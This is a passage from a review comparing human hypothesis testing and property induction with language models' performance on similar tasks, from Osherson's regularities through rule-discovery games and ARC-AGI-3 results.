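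They compared the two models against the predictions of 30 people. For each of ten hidden rules, such as "a red is the largest piece", participants saw one scene that fitted, built and tested seven more, and then predicted which of eight new scenes would fit. They were right 66% of the time, against 50% by chance. The model that starts from examples matched their predictions better and needed less computation. Participants also wrote down their guesses at the rules, but the comparison did not use these guesses, so it is only indirect evidence of how participants arrived at a rule.

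### The same evidence in a different order

Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2024), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, used the eggs and sticks to test whether people's early ideas limit their later ones. Everyone saw the same six examples. The egg had both stripes and spots in three of them and no spots in the other three. Participants guessed the rule after the first three examples and again after all six.

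Bramley and colleagues report that nobody who started with the spotted eggs found the exact rule. Several of these participants proposed that spots remove segments and stripes add them, except that a single stripe changes nothing. This complicated rule explains four of the six examples. Almost half of those who started with the eggs without spots found the correct rule. They predicted new cases with 45% accuracy, compared with 22%, close to chance, for those who started with the spotted eggs.

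Zhao and colleagues' model explains this by letting learners store a conclusion and reuse it as a single piece. When there are no spots, learners can fairly easily notice that the stick's length is multiplied by the number of stripes. Once they have stored that idea, they only have to subtract the spots. A learner who has stored a wrong idea will build on that instead. A learner who combined the basic operations at random would have a 1 in 31,104 chance of producing the correct rule on any try.

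These results are hard to reconcile with people weighing every possible rule from the start, but they do not show that people keep only one. Someone who kept three or four rules after the first examples would also be misled if none of them contained the right idea.

### One, a few or many

The best evidence that people hold a single hypothesis comes from tasks that record each person's successive choices, such as Levine's blank trials and the card experiments in which people learned all at once. The behavior of the student in Wason's study who announced one rule in four slightly different wordings also resembles making small edits to one hypothesis.

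But a single rule cannot easily explain why one person's confidence varies by degree, as when each participant's ratings declined gradually around 20 in Tenenbaum's number game. The errors in people's repeated guesses are also independent, which suggests that people can draw on more than one possibility.

A few hypotheses are enough to produce both patterns. A person who thinks of four ranges of numbers, three of which include 25, can rate 25 as 75% likely to fit without considering thousands of others, and may later act on only one of the four. The evidence best fits the view that people hold a few hypotheses and that the number varies. McKenzie notes that Bruner's participants used more sophisticated strategies when the task was less demanding, and that when it was very demanding, people who tried complex strategies sometimes did worse than those who used simple ones. According to Navarro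 and Perfors, experiments on whether it helps to consider several hypotheses have had mixed results.

The objection that a Bayesian modeller can explain any result is even more serious for the middle position, which gives the modeller extra freedom. If a person answers wrongly, the modeller can say they drew an improbable hypothesis, stopped searching too soon or started from a bad idea.

Bonawitz and colleagues limited this freedom by taking the starting probabilities from participants' own first guesses and the likelihoods from what participants had seen the blocks do. The model's predictions of how often people would change their minds could therefore be wrong, as they were for the children in the second experiment. Fränken and colleagues also started from each person's recorded first guess, which the modeller could not choose. Zhao and colleagues used the order of the examples to predict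 particular mistakes as well as lower accuracy.

The list of permitted edits is less constrained. Fränken and colleagues designed the small edits by hand, so the good fit may partly reflect which changes they chose to count as small. A stricter test would set the list using one group's revisions, then use it to predict the revisions of another group working on different rules.

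## Whether language models extend properties between categories as people do

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. An argument about robins and sparrows is a short piece of text, so researchers can ask a model and people the same questions and compare the answers.

The first comparisons measured the probabilities that models assign to sentences, instead of asking the models questions. In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) gave several models a sentence such as "Robins can dax" and measured the probability each then assigned to "All birds can dax". They tested 565 things in ten categories, including birds, furniture and tools. Models tend to repeat a phrase that has just appeared, whatever the category, so the researchers measured this tendency separately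 and subtracted it.

The adjusted scores correlated with people's typicality ratings at 0.27 to 0.45, depending on the model. Typical premises made general conclusions more probable, but the gap between typical and atypical premises was smaller than in people's ratings. Larger models did hardly any better than small ones.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 792 pairs

In 2023, Han and colleagues made a much broader comparison using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They chose 24 kinds each of mammals, birds and vehicles. They built 24 pairs of arguments in each domain for each of Osherson's eleven regularities, for a total of 792 pairs. They recruited 120 people online and kept the 110 who passed attention checks. Each person judged 66 pairs, so every pair received about nine judgements.

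The table shows the number of domains, out of three, in which people and models reliably preferred the argument that should be stronger. "Reversed" means they reliably preferred the other argument.

| Regularity | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Premise typicality | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Conclusion specificity | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Monotonicity (general) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Monotonicity (specific) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
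| Diversity (general) | 0, 1 reversed | 2 | 0 |
| Diversity (specific) | 0, 1 reversed | 0 | 0 |
| Nonmonotonicity (general) | 3 | 2 | 0, 1 reversed |
| Nonmonotonicity (specific) | 2 | 0, 3 reversed | 0 |
| Asymmetry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inclusion fallacy | 1 | 0, 1 reversed | 0 |

GPT-3.5 often seemed to respond to superficial features, such as which argument came first. In an earlier test that presented each pair of arguments in both orders, it had shown the effects of similarity, typicality and specificity. GPT-4 matched people well on these three effects and on general monotonicity.

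GPT-4's one clear failure was specific nonmonotonicity, in which adding a premise weakens an argument. Most people find "flies, therefore bees" stronger than "flies and orangutans, therefore bees". On such pairs, GPT-4 reliably chose the argument with the extra premise in all three domains, often explaining that more examples make a conclusion stronger. People seem to consider how someone chose the premises, and Han and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 does not.

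This does not match people's judgments, but it may not be an error, since the fact about orangutans is not evidence that bees lack the property. On the inclusion fallacy, GPT-4 also departed from the expected answer, but its answer was better. For birds, it reliably favored the more specific conclusion, as logic requires, while people were evenly divided.

The researchers also favoured GPT-4 by giving it help that the human participants did not get. They tried four versions of the instructions and reported the results from the one that worked best, which told the model it was an expert and asked it to write down its reasoning before answering.

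In a second experiment, 610 people rated 1,168 arguments between them, scoring the strength of each from 0 to 100. Han and colleagues compared the language models with the similarity-coverage model, which they supplied with people's similarity ratings. For arguments about a specific animal or vehicle, GPT-4 predicted people's ratings almost as well as the similarity-coverage model did. But when an argument drew a conclusion about all mammals from one mammal, GPT-4's ratings did not correlate with people's, and GPT-3.5 did better.

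Han and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's final training stage, which used people's feedback to make its answers more acceptable, may have discouraged it from drawing broad conclusions. A version of GPT-3.5 with similar training responded to almost a quarter of the general arguments by expressing neutrality or suggesting that the answer was hard to determine. Such replies are sensible for a question about an unknown property of all mammals, but they show little about which premises the model treats as better evidence.

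*Inductive reasoning in minds and machines* (2024) is less favourable to the models, reporting that leading language models do not reproduce the patterns of human induction by themselves. Several of the main findings do appear, however, when psychological theories are applied to what the models have learned about categories. Han and colleagues had tried something similar by asking GPT-4 how alike the animals were and feeding its answers into the similarity-coverage model. This predicted people's ratings better than GPT-4's direct answers did for three of the six sets of specific arguments, and worse for two. So GPT-4's direct answers already reflected most of what it had learned about similarity, at least for arguments of this kind.

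### Later models

Nobody seems to have published results on the 792 pairs for models from 2025 or 2026. The closest test of GPT-4's weakness is in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025), which gave five models, including GPT-4's successor GPT-4o, a version of Tenenbaum's number game and compared their answers with those of 606 people from an earlier study.

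As people saw more examples, they increasingly answered in line with the smallest hypothesis that fitted, as the size principle predicts. When the researchers simply asked whether a further number would fit, the models mostly showed no such change, though GPT-4o shifted slightly in the same direction as people after three or four examples. Llama-3-8B answered "yes" to 85% of the questions, compared with 24% for people.

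When the researchers then added facts about the numbers to the question, such as that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two, GPT-4o's answers came very close to people's. The model already contained this knowledge, because it could answer direct questions about such properties almost perfectly. People similarly tend to overlook that sparrows are animals until someone reminds them.

Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that the same failure to consider the relevant hypotheses could explain why GPT-4 has trouble with nonmonotonicity. This would fit the argument about several kinds of bear, where the examples are suspiciously alike. It fits the argument about flies and orangutans less well, because two such different animals favour a large hypothesis, such as all animals, which includes bees.

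A more recent study changed the wording of the premise and kept the categories the same. Susan Gelman and colleagues found in 2002 that adults and 4-year-olds are most willing to extend a property to a new bear when they hear that "all bears" have it, less willing when they hear "bears", and least willing when they hear "some bears". Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, repeated the experiment with models that accept pictures and text. They first checked whether ten models could recognise what was in a picture and answer simple questions about "all" and "some". At least two could do both reliably, and these two showed the same order as people.

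All ten models were small, and GPT-4o is several generations old, so these results don't show whether the strongest current models still differ from people on nonmonotonicity.

### Similarity and category membership inside the models

A model could match people's judgements because it has learned which things belong to which category, or only because it has learned which things are alike. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations in four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used arguments from a category to its members, such as "birds are daxable, therefore robins are daxable", rather than from one bird to another.

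They paired the members of each of 44 categories with an equal number of non-members. Half of the non-members were as similar to the category as possible, and half were as dissimilar as possible. Bees, for example, are very similar to birds by a measure based on people's judgements, and cabinets are not.

The models' answers matched category membership 79% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and the measure of similarity. The models were also more inclined to say "yes" when the two things were more alike. The correlation was 0.59 to 0.68 when similarity was measured by people's judgements, and 0.26 to 0.42 when it was measured by how words are used. On average, the models leaned towards "yes" for members, even dissimilar ones, and seldom did so for similar non-members.

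This resembles Sloman's finding that people extend a property from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins. But Sloman did not test things outside the category, such as bats. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that psychologists do this, because people might also use category membership to decide whether a property carries over at all, and similarity to decide how confident to be. A lower answer for penguins is not necessarily a mistake, since "Birds are daxable" can be true even if penguins are not.

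The researchers then looked for the part of the models' internal activity that encodes whether one thing is a kind of another. They copied part of a model's activity on one question into its run on a second question and checked whether the answer changed as it should. For instance, activity copied from a question about birds and robins should change the answer to a question about two unrelated things from "no" to "yes".

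This worked in 80% to 90% of cases at the best location in each model. The researchers then used only dissimilar members and similar non-members, so that similarity pointed to the wrong answer. The success rate fell to 63–67% with the similarity measure based on people's judgements and to 81–85% with the one based on word use. The activity that carries category membership thus seems to carry similarity as well, and a model of this kind has no list of categories separate from similarity.

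### Teaching models invented categories

A model's training text contains many sentences about robins and birds, so it is hard to know which sentences produced a given judgement. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, avoided this problem by inventing things and their properties and teaching them to models.

They began with eight things that had made-up names such as "bisder" and "ruper". The eight formed four pairs, and the pairs formed two groups of four things. Each pair, each group and the whole set had two properties of its own. The pair bisder and ruper therefore had six properties in common. Each of them shared four with the other members of its group and two with the remaining things.

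The researchers turned these facts into sentences like "Research confirms that bisder gruffles deakly". No sentence mentioned a pair or a group. They mixed the sentences into the ordinary training text of two model families, Pythia and OLMo 2, with models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The invented facts made up about 2% to 4% of the text during 5,000 training steps.

One further property was the actual test. The models read that bisder had it but never read that ruper did. Each of the six things outside the pair also had a property that no other thing had. The researchers could then measure how much more strongly the models connected ruper with bisder's special property than with the special properties of the other six:

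advantage = log P(bisder's property | ruper) − average log P(an outsider's property | ruper)

If a model gave bisder's property a probability of 3% and each of the others 1%, the advantage would be log 3, or about 1.1. If pairs made no difference, it would be 0.

In the two models that the researchers followed most closely, with 160 million and one billion parameters, a property learned for one thing spread to its partner clearly more than properties spread from outside the pair. When the researchers left out the shared properties, so that nothing in the text indicated which things belonged together, the difference disappeared. This is strong evidence that the shared properties caused it. Each repetition of the experiment also used new names and properties, so an accident of spelling is an unlikely explanation.

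The models' internal activity changed in the same way. The more properties two things shared, the more similar the activity they produced. A standard grouping method recovered the hierarchy from these similarities alone, perfectly for the larger model and almost perfectly for the smaller one, which it could not do before the training. The judgements provide less detail because the measure averages over all six outsiders, so it does not show whether a property spread more to the rest of ruper's group than to the other group.

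Models trained on more ordinary text before the invented sentences showed a larger advantage. Larger models showed a smaller advantage when the number of invented sentences stayed the same. Sobotka and colleagues propose that a large model can quickly memorise each fact separately, so it has less need to use what the invented things have in common. In the Pythia family, larger models did memorise the facts faster and generalise more slowly.

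That explanation is plausible but unproven. Each model kept the learning rate from its original training. This rate sets how much each example changes the model, so the models may have differed in more than size. Developers also normally give larger models more data, and the result might be different with more sentences about the invented things. This finding therefore does not show that large models generally extend properties less well than small ones.

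Once training no longer included the invented sentences, both the facts the models had learned and their tendency to generalise faded within a few hundred steps.

Another experiment was closer to the task psychologists give people, who already know the categories and learn only the property. The researchers taught two models only the shared properties and introduced the special ones in the question. The models still extended a special property mainly within the pair. When the question repeatedly described a different grouping, the models gradually switched to it. The 4-year-olds who learned about the jobs of different dog breeds adjusted to new information in a similar way.

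### Text that people wrote

A match between a model's answers and people's is weaker evidence if the model's training text described the experiment. Han and colleagues wrote most of their arguments themselves, so GPT-4's training text is unlikely to have included those exact pairs. But they warn that it probably included the article by Osherson and colleagues, which describes the regularities and the expected answers.

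In their results, GPT-4 showed a diversity effect for general conclusions about mammals and birds, which agrees with the article, but the people in the same experiment did not. GPT-4 may therefore have learned what psychologists say about such arguments, although writing down its reasoning first might also have produced the effect. Knowledge of the article cannot explain all of its answers, because the article also reports that adding orangutans weakens the argument from flies to bees, and GPT-4 chose the argument with orangutans as the stronger one.

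Even without articles on psychology, the training text contains many inferences that people have already made. A model could learn to reproduce the conclusions without doing anything like the reasoning behind them. The experiment with invented things addresses much of this objection, because the names were new and none of the added sentences drew a conclusion about one thing from another. But the effect was stronger in models trained on more ordinary text, so patterns of generalisation learned from human writing may have contributed.

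*Making sense of transformer success* interprets Han and colleagues' results as showing that property induction is "realized" in language models. This conclusion is fair if property induction means a pattern of judgements, but not if it means the process by which people reach them. Very different processes can give nearly the same answers. For example, Kemp and Tenenbaum found that greatest similarity closely tracks the predictions of a Bayesian model.

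*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that, in a related rule-learning task, language models predict people's answers at least as well as the best Bayesian models do, but make different predictions about which rules people have inferred. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reports that models and people gave different answers in another related task. People extended a pattern in language in an almost all-or-none way, whereas the models relied on similarity of meaning.

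### Which human account the results favour

These studies support the similarity view most. GPT-4 agreed with people best on the regularities that similarity explains most easily, and the models taught about invented things generalised within a category from shared properties, without being given a rule or a name for the category. This makes it more plausible that people could acquire such tendencies in the same way, though it is not evidence that they do.

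The results do not clearly favour either version of that view. Sloman's feature-based model, in which an extra premise can never weaken an argument, predicts GPT-4's answer about flies and orangutans, while the similarity-coverage model predicts the human answer. But GPT-4 showed nonmonotonicity, which Sloman's model cannot produce, for general conclusions about mammals and birds, and the smaller models treated category membership as more than a matter of degree.

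Researchers have tested the other accounts less. Han and colleagues informally tried a few causal arguments, and GPT-4 seemed to respond to the direction of the cause, as people do when they judge an argument from carrots to rabbits stronger than one from rabbits to carrots. It seemed likely to have more trouble with how people's judgements change depending on the property.

The Bayesian view also predicts the main result with the invented things. Bisder and ruper share all six of their known properties, so Sloman's formula gives the argument from one to the other a strength of 6/6, compared with 4/6 or 2/6 for the other arguments. A Bayesian who takes priors from known properties, as Heit proposed, or from a tree, as Kemp and Tenenbaum did, would favour the same pair. To tell these accounts apart, researchers could teach a model that two things share a category name but few properties, much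 as Gelman and Markman did when they showed children a blackbird, a flamingo and a bat.

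## Whether language models test hypotheses as people do

In a rule-discovery task, a model has to choose its own evidence, as Wason's participants did, whereas the models in the previous section judged evidence that researchers had chosen. A model can fail because it tests uninformative cases, never generates the right rule, or cannot apply a rule it has found. Researchers have studied all three kinds of failure, starting with Wason's task.

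### The number task with hidden rules of many kinds

In *Failing to Falsify*, Ayush Jhaveri and colleagues adapted the number task for eleven language models. Each game began with three whole numbers between −99 and 100 that fitted a hidden rule. The model then stated its best guess at the rule, tried three new numbers, and repeated this 45 times. It learned whether the numbers fitted, but never whether its guess was right. The researchers counted a game as a success if any guess matched the rule, even if the model later dropped that guess.

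Success ranged from 6% of the 80 games for the weakest model to 73% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six of the eleven entries are three Qwen3 models, each tested with and without writing out its reasoning before answering, so comparing each pair shows the effect of step-by-step reasoning. A negative test here means trying numbers that should not fit if the model's current guess is right.

| Model | Success, answering at once | Success, reasoning first | Negative tests per 100 positive, answering at once | Negative tests per 100 positive, reasoning first |
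|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 35 | 15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 72 | 19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 50 | 14 |

Reasoning made all three models more successful, although they made relatively fewer negative tests. The improvement must have come from something else, such as thinking of better rules or learning more from each answer. Across all the models and instructions, however, those that made more negative tests tended to succeed more often.

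Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two kinds of instruction that psychologists had devised for people. One told the model to pick a feature of the previous example and try numbers that were opposite in that respect. The other used the DAX and MED labels. The six models that reasoned before answering found the rule in 42% of games without these instructions and 56% with them, averaging over the two kinds. For the five models that answered at once, the instruction to try opposites raised the average from 19% to 25%, but the DAX and MED labels lowered it to 13%.

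The labels helped most when the rule was about the numbers' signs, as in "all positive". The six reasoning models found such rules in roughly 14% of games without help and 72% with the labels. Starting numbers such as 97, 67, 37 give little reason to try negative numbers until the model has to describe what a MED might be. For rules about number properties, such as all three being prime, the labels lowered success from about 65% to 57%.

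Training can make some of this benefit last. After the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on tests it had produced when told to think of opposites, it did about as well without the instruction as it had with it. It also improved on a different task, finding out which objects switch on a machine. It solved 60% of a set of competition mathematics problems within six attempts, compared with 33% before the training.

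### A game about sense organs

In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) replaced the numbers 2, 4, 6 with words, partly because that sequence very probably appears in the models' training text. Twelve models each played 100 games. The hidden rule was a broad category, such as "animal" or "body part", and the three starting examples came from a narrower category inside it. On each of up to 20 turns, the player could test three new items or guess the rule. A separate run of the same model answered the player.

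One game that OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat won began with a thermoreceptor, a lateral line (an organ fish use to sense movement in the water) and a third eye. The hidden rule was "body part". The model first guessed that the rule was specialised sensory organs and tried three more, including the electroreceptor, and all three fitted. It then tried a retina, a cochlea and a neuron, expecting the neuron to break the rule, and the set did not fit.

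That answer agreed with the player's hypothesis but could not distinguish it from the real rule, because the model giving the answers evidently did not count a single cell as a body part. Next, the player tested whether the rule covered only unusual senses. It added a taste bud to two exotic organs, and all three fitted the rule. It then guessed "sensory organs or sensory receptors", which was wrong.

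The player then checked a retina, a cochlea and the smell-sensitive lining of the nose, which all fitted. On its sixth turn, it tried a heart, a kidney and a lung, which also fitted, although they lay outside every hypothesis it had held. It then guessed "anatomical body parts" and won. The sixth turn was decisive because it was a negative test that got a "yes", like 1, 7, 23 in Wason's task. The wrong guess also helped, much as a wrong announcement helped many of Wason's students.

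GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of its games, the most of any model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B won 68%, and the best model that answered without extended reasoning won 41%. GPT-5-Nano won only 12% despite reasoning at length. Across the twelve models, those that made a larger share of positive tests tended to win less often, with a correlation of −0.78.

The same pattern appeared within individual models. When GPT-5.2-Chat won, about 20% of its tests were positive, compared with about 50% when it lost. Bertolazzi and colleagues used all 1,200 games to estimate how the chance of winning changed with the share of positive tests. Their figures imply that a typical model would win about 88% of games if it made only negative tests and about 10% if it made only positive ones.

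### Why these games punish positive tests

Klayman and Ha's analysis explains much of the effect, so positive testing may be a less serious fault than it appears from these numbers. A player that thinks the rule is "sense organs" when it is "body parts" is in the same position as Wason's students, and only a negative test can reveal the mistake. Bertolazzi and colleagues chose the starting examples to produce this situation, and it held in more than half of the test turns for almost every model. They also say that negative tests are not always better.

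The advice would reverse if the player's hypothesis were broader than the rule. If the player thought the rule was "body parts" and it was really "sense organs", trying a heart, a kidney and a lung would be a positive test and would expose the mistake at once. The correlation of −0.78 therefore shows which models cope well with rules broader than they first appear, but not that models which prefer positive tests would do badly at finding rules in general. Starting with a narrow hypothesis is also as reasonable in these games as it was after 2, 4, 6, because the size principle favours it.

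Results from the number games are more mixed. The researchers paired starting numbers such as 97, 67, 37 with four different hidden rules: all prime, no number larger than the one before, all positive, and at least one prime. If a model starts with the hypothesis "descending primes", every sequence that fits it also fits all four rules, so positive tests will never show that it is wrong.

But a model that begins with "positive numbers" when the rule is "all prime" is in the opposite position. Only a quarter of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 are prime, so three random ones will all be prime once in 64 tries, and a positive test would reveal the mistake the other 63 times. Jhaveri and colleagues mention Klayman and Ha's point but did not record how each guess was related to the rule, so we cannot tell from their counts how often a positive test was a poor choice.

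To find a general fault, researchers would need to vary how much the rule covers and see whether models adjust their tests accordingly. People adjust theirs to some extent, as did the players who searched for ships of different sizes. Neither study varied coverage systematically for this purpose, and neither tested people on its games.

The models can't be compared directly with Wason's students, who, unlike the models in the number games, chose when to announce a rule and learned whether it was right. Wason also counted incompatible sets differently. Still, only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests in the word games were positive, which is striking because people usually prefer positive tests. The model may be less inclined than people to make positive tests, or people might also test differently when the examples are words.

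### Losing the thread

Models lost the word games because of poor hypotheses as well as poor tests. In lost games, they more often held hypotheses that overlapped the rule only partly or not at all. Stronger models also turned to hypotheses about the spelling or sound of the words, and GPT-5.2-Chat did so at least once in 92% of the games it lost.

In one of these games, the rule was "artifact" and the examples were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid. The model broadened its guesses from coils to electrical parts and then to "man-made components of engineered systems", which was close but wrong. It next tried a chair, a car and a computer, which all fitted the rule. It could have solved the game by dropping the words about components, but it proposed instead that the words all contained the letter "o", although neither "chair" nor "car" does. It later guessed "non-living things" and "countable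 nouns" and ran out of turns.

In the experiments by Fränken and colleagues, people who revised a rule usually kept most of it and changed a small part. This game required that kind of small edit. The model had already made several good negative tests, so more of them would probably not have helped unless it also used the answers to correct its existing rule.

### Proposing a rule and applying it

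In 2023, a language model could often state a rule that it could not follow. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 examples and asked for rules that explained them. A separate program checked the rules against the examples and reported the errors, and GPT-4 then revised its best rule. GPT-4 did not choose the examples, so the experiment tested how well it could think of rules, not how well it could search for evidence.

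GPT-4 found rules that gave the right output for every new case in 61% of problems about lists of numbers, with up to three rounds and five rules to choose from in each. In another task, it had to work out how made-up words translate into sequences of colour names. Its rules completely solved more than 80% of these problems when a program applied them, but almost none when GPT-4 applied them itself.

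People who have worked out a rule are usually expected to be able to use it, although Qiu and colleagues did not run every part of their experiment with people. They did compare people and GPT-4 when some outputs in the examples were wrong. Both did worse with these errors, but GPT-4's performance fell by a larger proportion.

The researchers also asked people to write rules for some of the same problems. For lists, GPT-4's rules were often as good as people's or better. For small grids of coloured squares, its rules were long and hard to follow. In one problem, people wrote that the yellow shape falls and that any row it completes disappears, as in Tetris. GPT-4 listed conditions for changing individual squares, based on their position and neighbours. When a rule failed, GPT-4 tended to add an exception. For example, it changed a rule that removed the value 2 to one that removed 6 if it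 was present and 2 otherwise. These small edits resemble some of the revisions people make and, like them, seldom fix a rule that was wrong from the start.

By 2026, the main difficulty for language models had shifted from following rules to finding them, at least in some games. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 text games whose rules and goals a player must discover by experiment. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, "knaves" start telling the truth when "knights" outnumber them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games. When the researchers gave it a short description of the rules and the goal, but no advice on strategy, it won 69.

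The comparison with GPT-4 is loose because the games are different and require the player to gather its own evidence. But once the model knew the rules, it could plan and act on them. It also almost stopped using a practice area that many of the games provide, so it had apparently been using it to find out how things worked. This is good evidence, from the same model playing the same games twice, that finding the rules was the obstacle.

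### The rules behind correct answers

A model can also solve a puzzle with a rule people would not have had in mind. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must apply the same change to a new grid and state the rule.

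In one puzzle, the right answer was the colour in the middle of a row, and a person wrote that rule. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which received the colours as numbers, instead found the numbers that appeared least often and took the second smallest. This worked for all the examples and happened to give the right answer for the new grid. As with the rocket ships, two solvers can agree on every case they have seen and still give different answers on the next one.

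OpenAI's o3 produced the right grid for about 76% of the puzzles when it received them as numbers, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of the correct grids from both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for people. The stated rule matched the grid in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked, so the rules are a fair guide to what the models did.

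The human figure is less certain than it looks because the rule was missing or too unclear to classify for about 19% of people's correct answers, and the researchers had no rules from people who answered wrongly. People also saw pictures rather than grids of numbers. Someone given a grid might notice patterns in the numbers too, but Beger and colleagues point out that nobody has tested this.

The models did much worse with pictures, partly because they had trouble carrying out rules they had found. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 5.8%. For o3, the figures were 40.0% and 29.2%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, which would make an answer wrong even if the rule was right. Counting correct grids therefore overestimates how well the models find humanlike rules when they see numbers and underestimates it when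 they see pictures.

### Finding rules by acting

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of games designed to test whether a model can learn an unfamiliar world by acting in it. The player sees a grid and can take a few actions, but nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. The score depends partly on how few actions the player needs. People can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation released them in March 2026, and the best model it tested at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026).

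ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses 160 recorded games and the models' written reasoning to examine how the two models, which both scored under 1%, went wrong. The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned within six moves that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should aim the container to copy a pattern.

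Early success could also keep a model from correcting a mistake. The first level of another game was easy enough that Opus 4.7 cleared it in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept this belief and never recovered. Wason's students were in a similar position when they heard "yes" to numbers that fitted both their own rule and his.

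Opus 4.7 tended to commit to one wrong hypothesis, whereas GPT-5.5 considered many without committing to the right one. In a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but kept returning to other possibilities, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and never settled on a plan. Comparisons with familiar games had helped people describe the rules of Qiu's grids briefly, but here a superficial resemblance led the models to waste actions on rules that did not apply.

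Scores on ARC Prize's standard setup then rose very quickly.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score on the standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The July results come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the September result comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. For models released in November, ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These scores probably come from adapted setups too, because the same list gives GPT-6 nearly 100% rather than 62.7%.

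On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, while the adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the standard setup because its reasoning was lost after every action. People remember why they tried something, so the adapted setup is closer to their situation in this respect.

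On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison is demanding because the median covers only people who completed the level. The roughly 500 people were members of the public, whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize had expected that even models that won would need far more exploration than people, but the best models did not. Astra also recorded its findings as compact logical rules, in a shorthand it made up for each game.

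These results show that the strongest models can find the rules of such games with less trial and error than most people, but they do not show whether the models choose tests as people do. A model might take fewer actions because it runs better experiments, makes better first guesses or plans better once it knows the rule. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people and models to state a hypothesis and a prediction before each action, much as Wason asked his students for their reasons.

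Some of the early difficulty may have had little to do with testing hypotheses. When Battleday and colleagues rewrote five of the ARC-AGI-3 games as short lines of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people took. Reading the grids was probably part of the problem, as it was for the models that saw Beger's puzzles as pictures, but five games are too few to show how large a part.

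A high score on ARC-AGI-3 also does not guarantee success in other games with hidden rules. Claude Opus 5 won 50 of Battleday and colleagues' 70 text games. An agent built on the same model had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but it did no better than Opus 5 alone on the 20 hardest text games. The researchers finished these runs in August 2026, before the release of GPT-6 and Fable 5.2, so newer models may do better.

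At least one person beat each of the 70 games on a first attempt, but a typical person might not win them all. Many players came from puzzle communities, some played a single game for over an hour, and the researchers do not report how often people failed. On the levels that both people and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed, people took 49 steps on average and the model took 46, a difference that could easily be due to chance.
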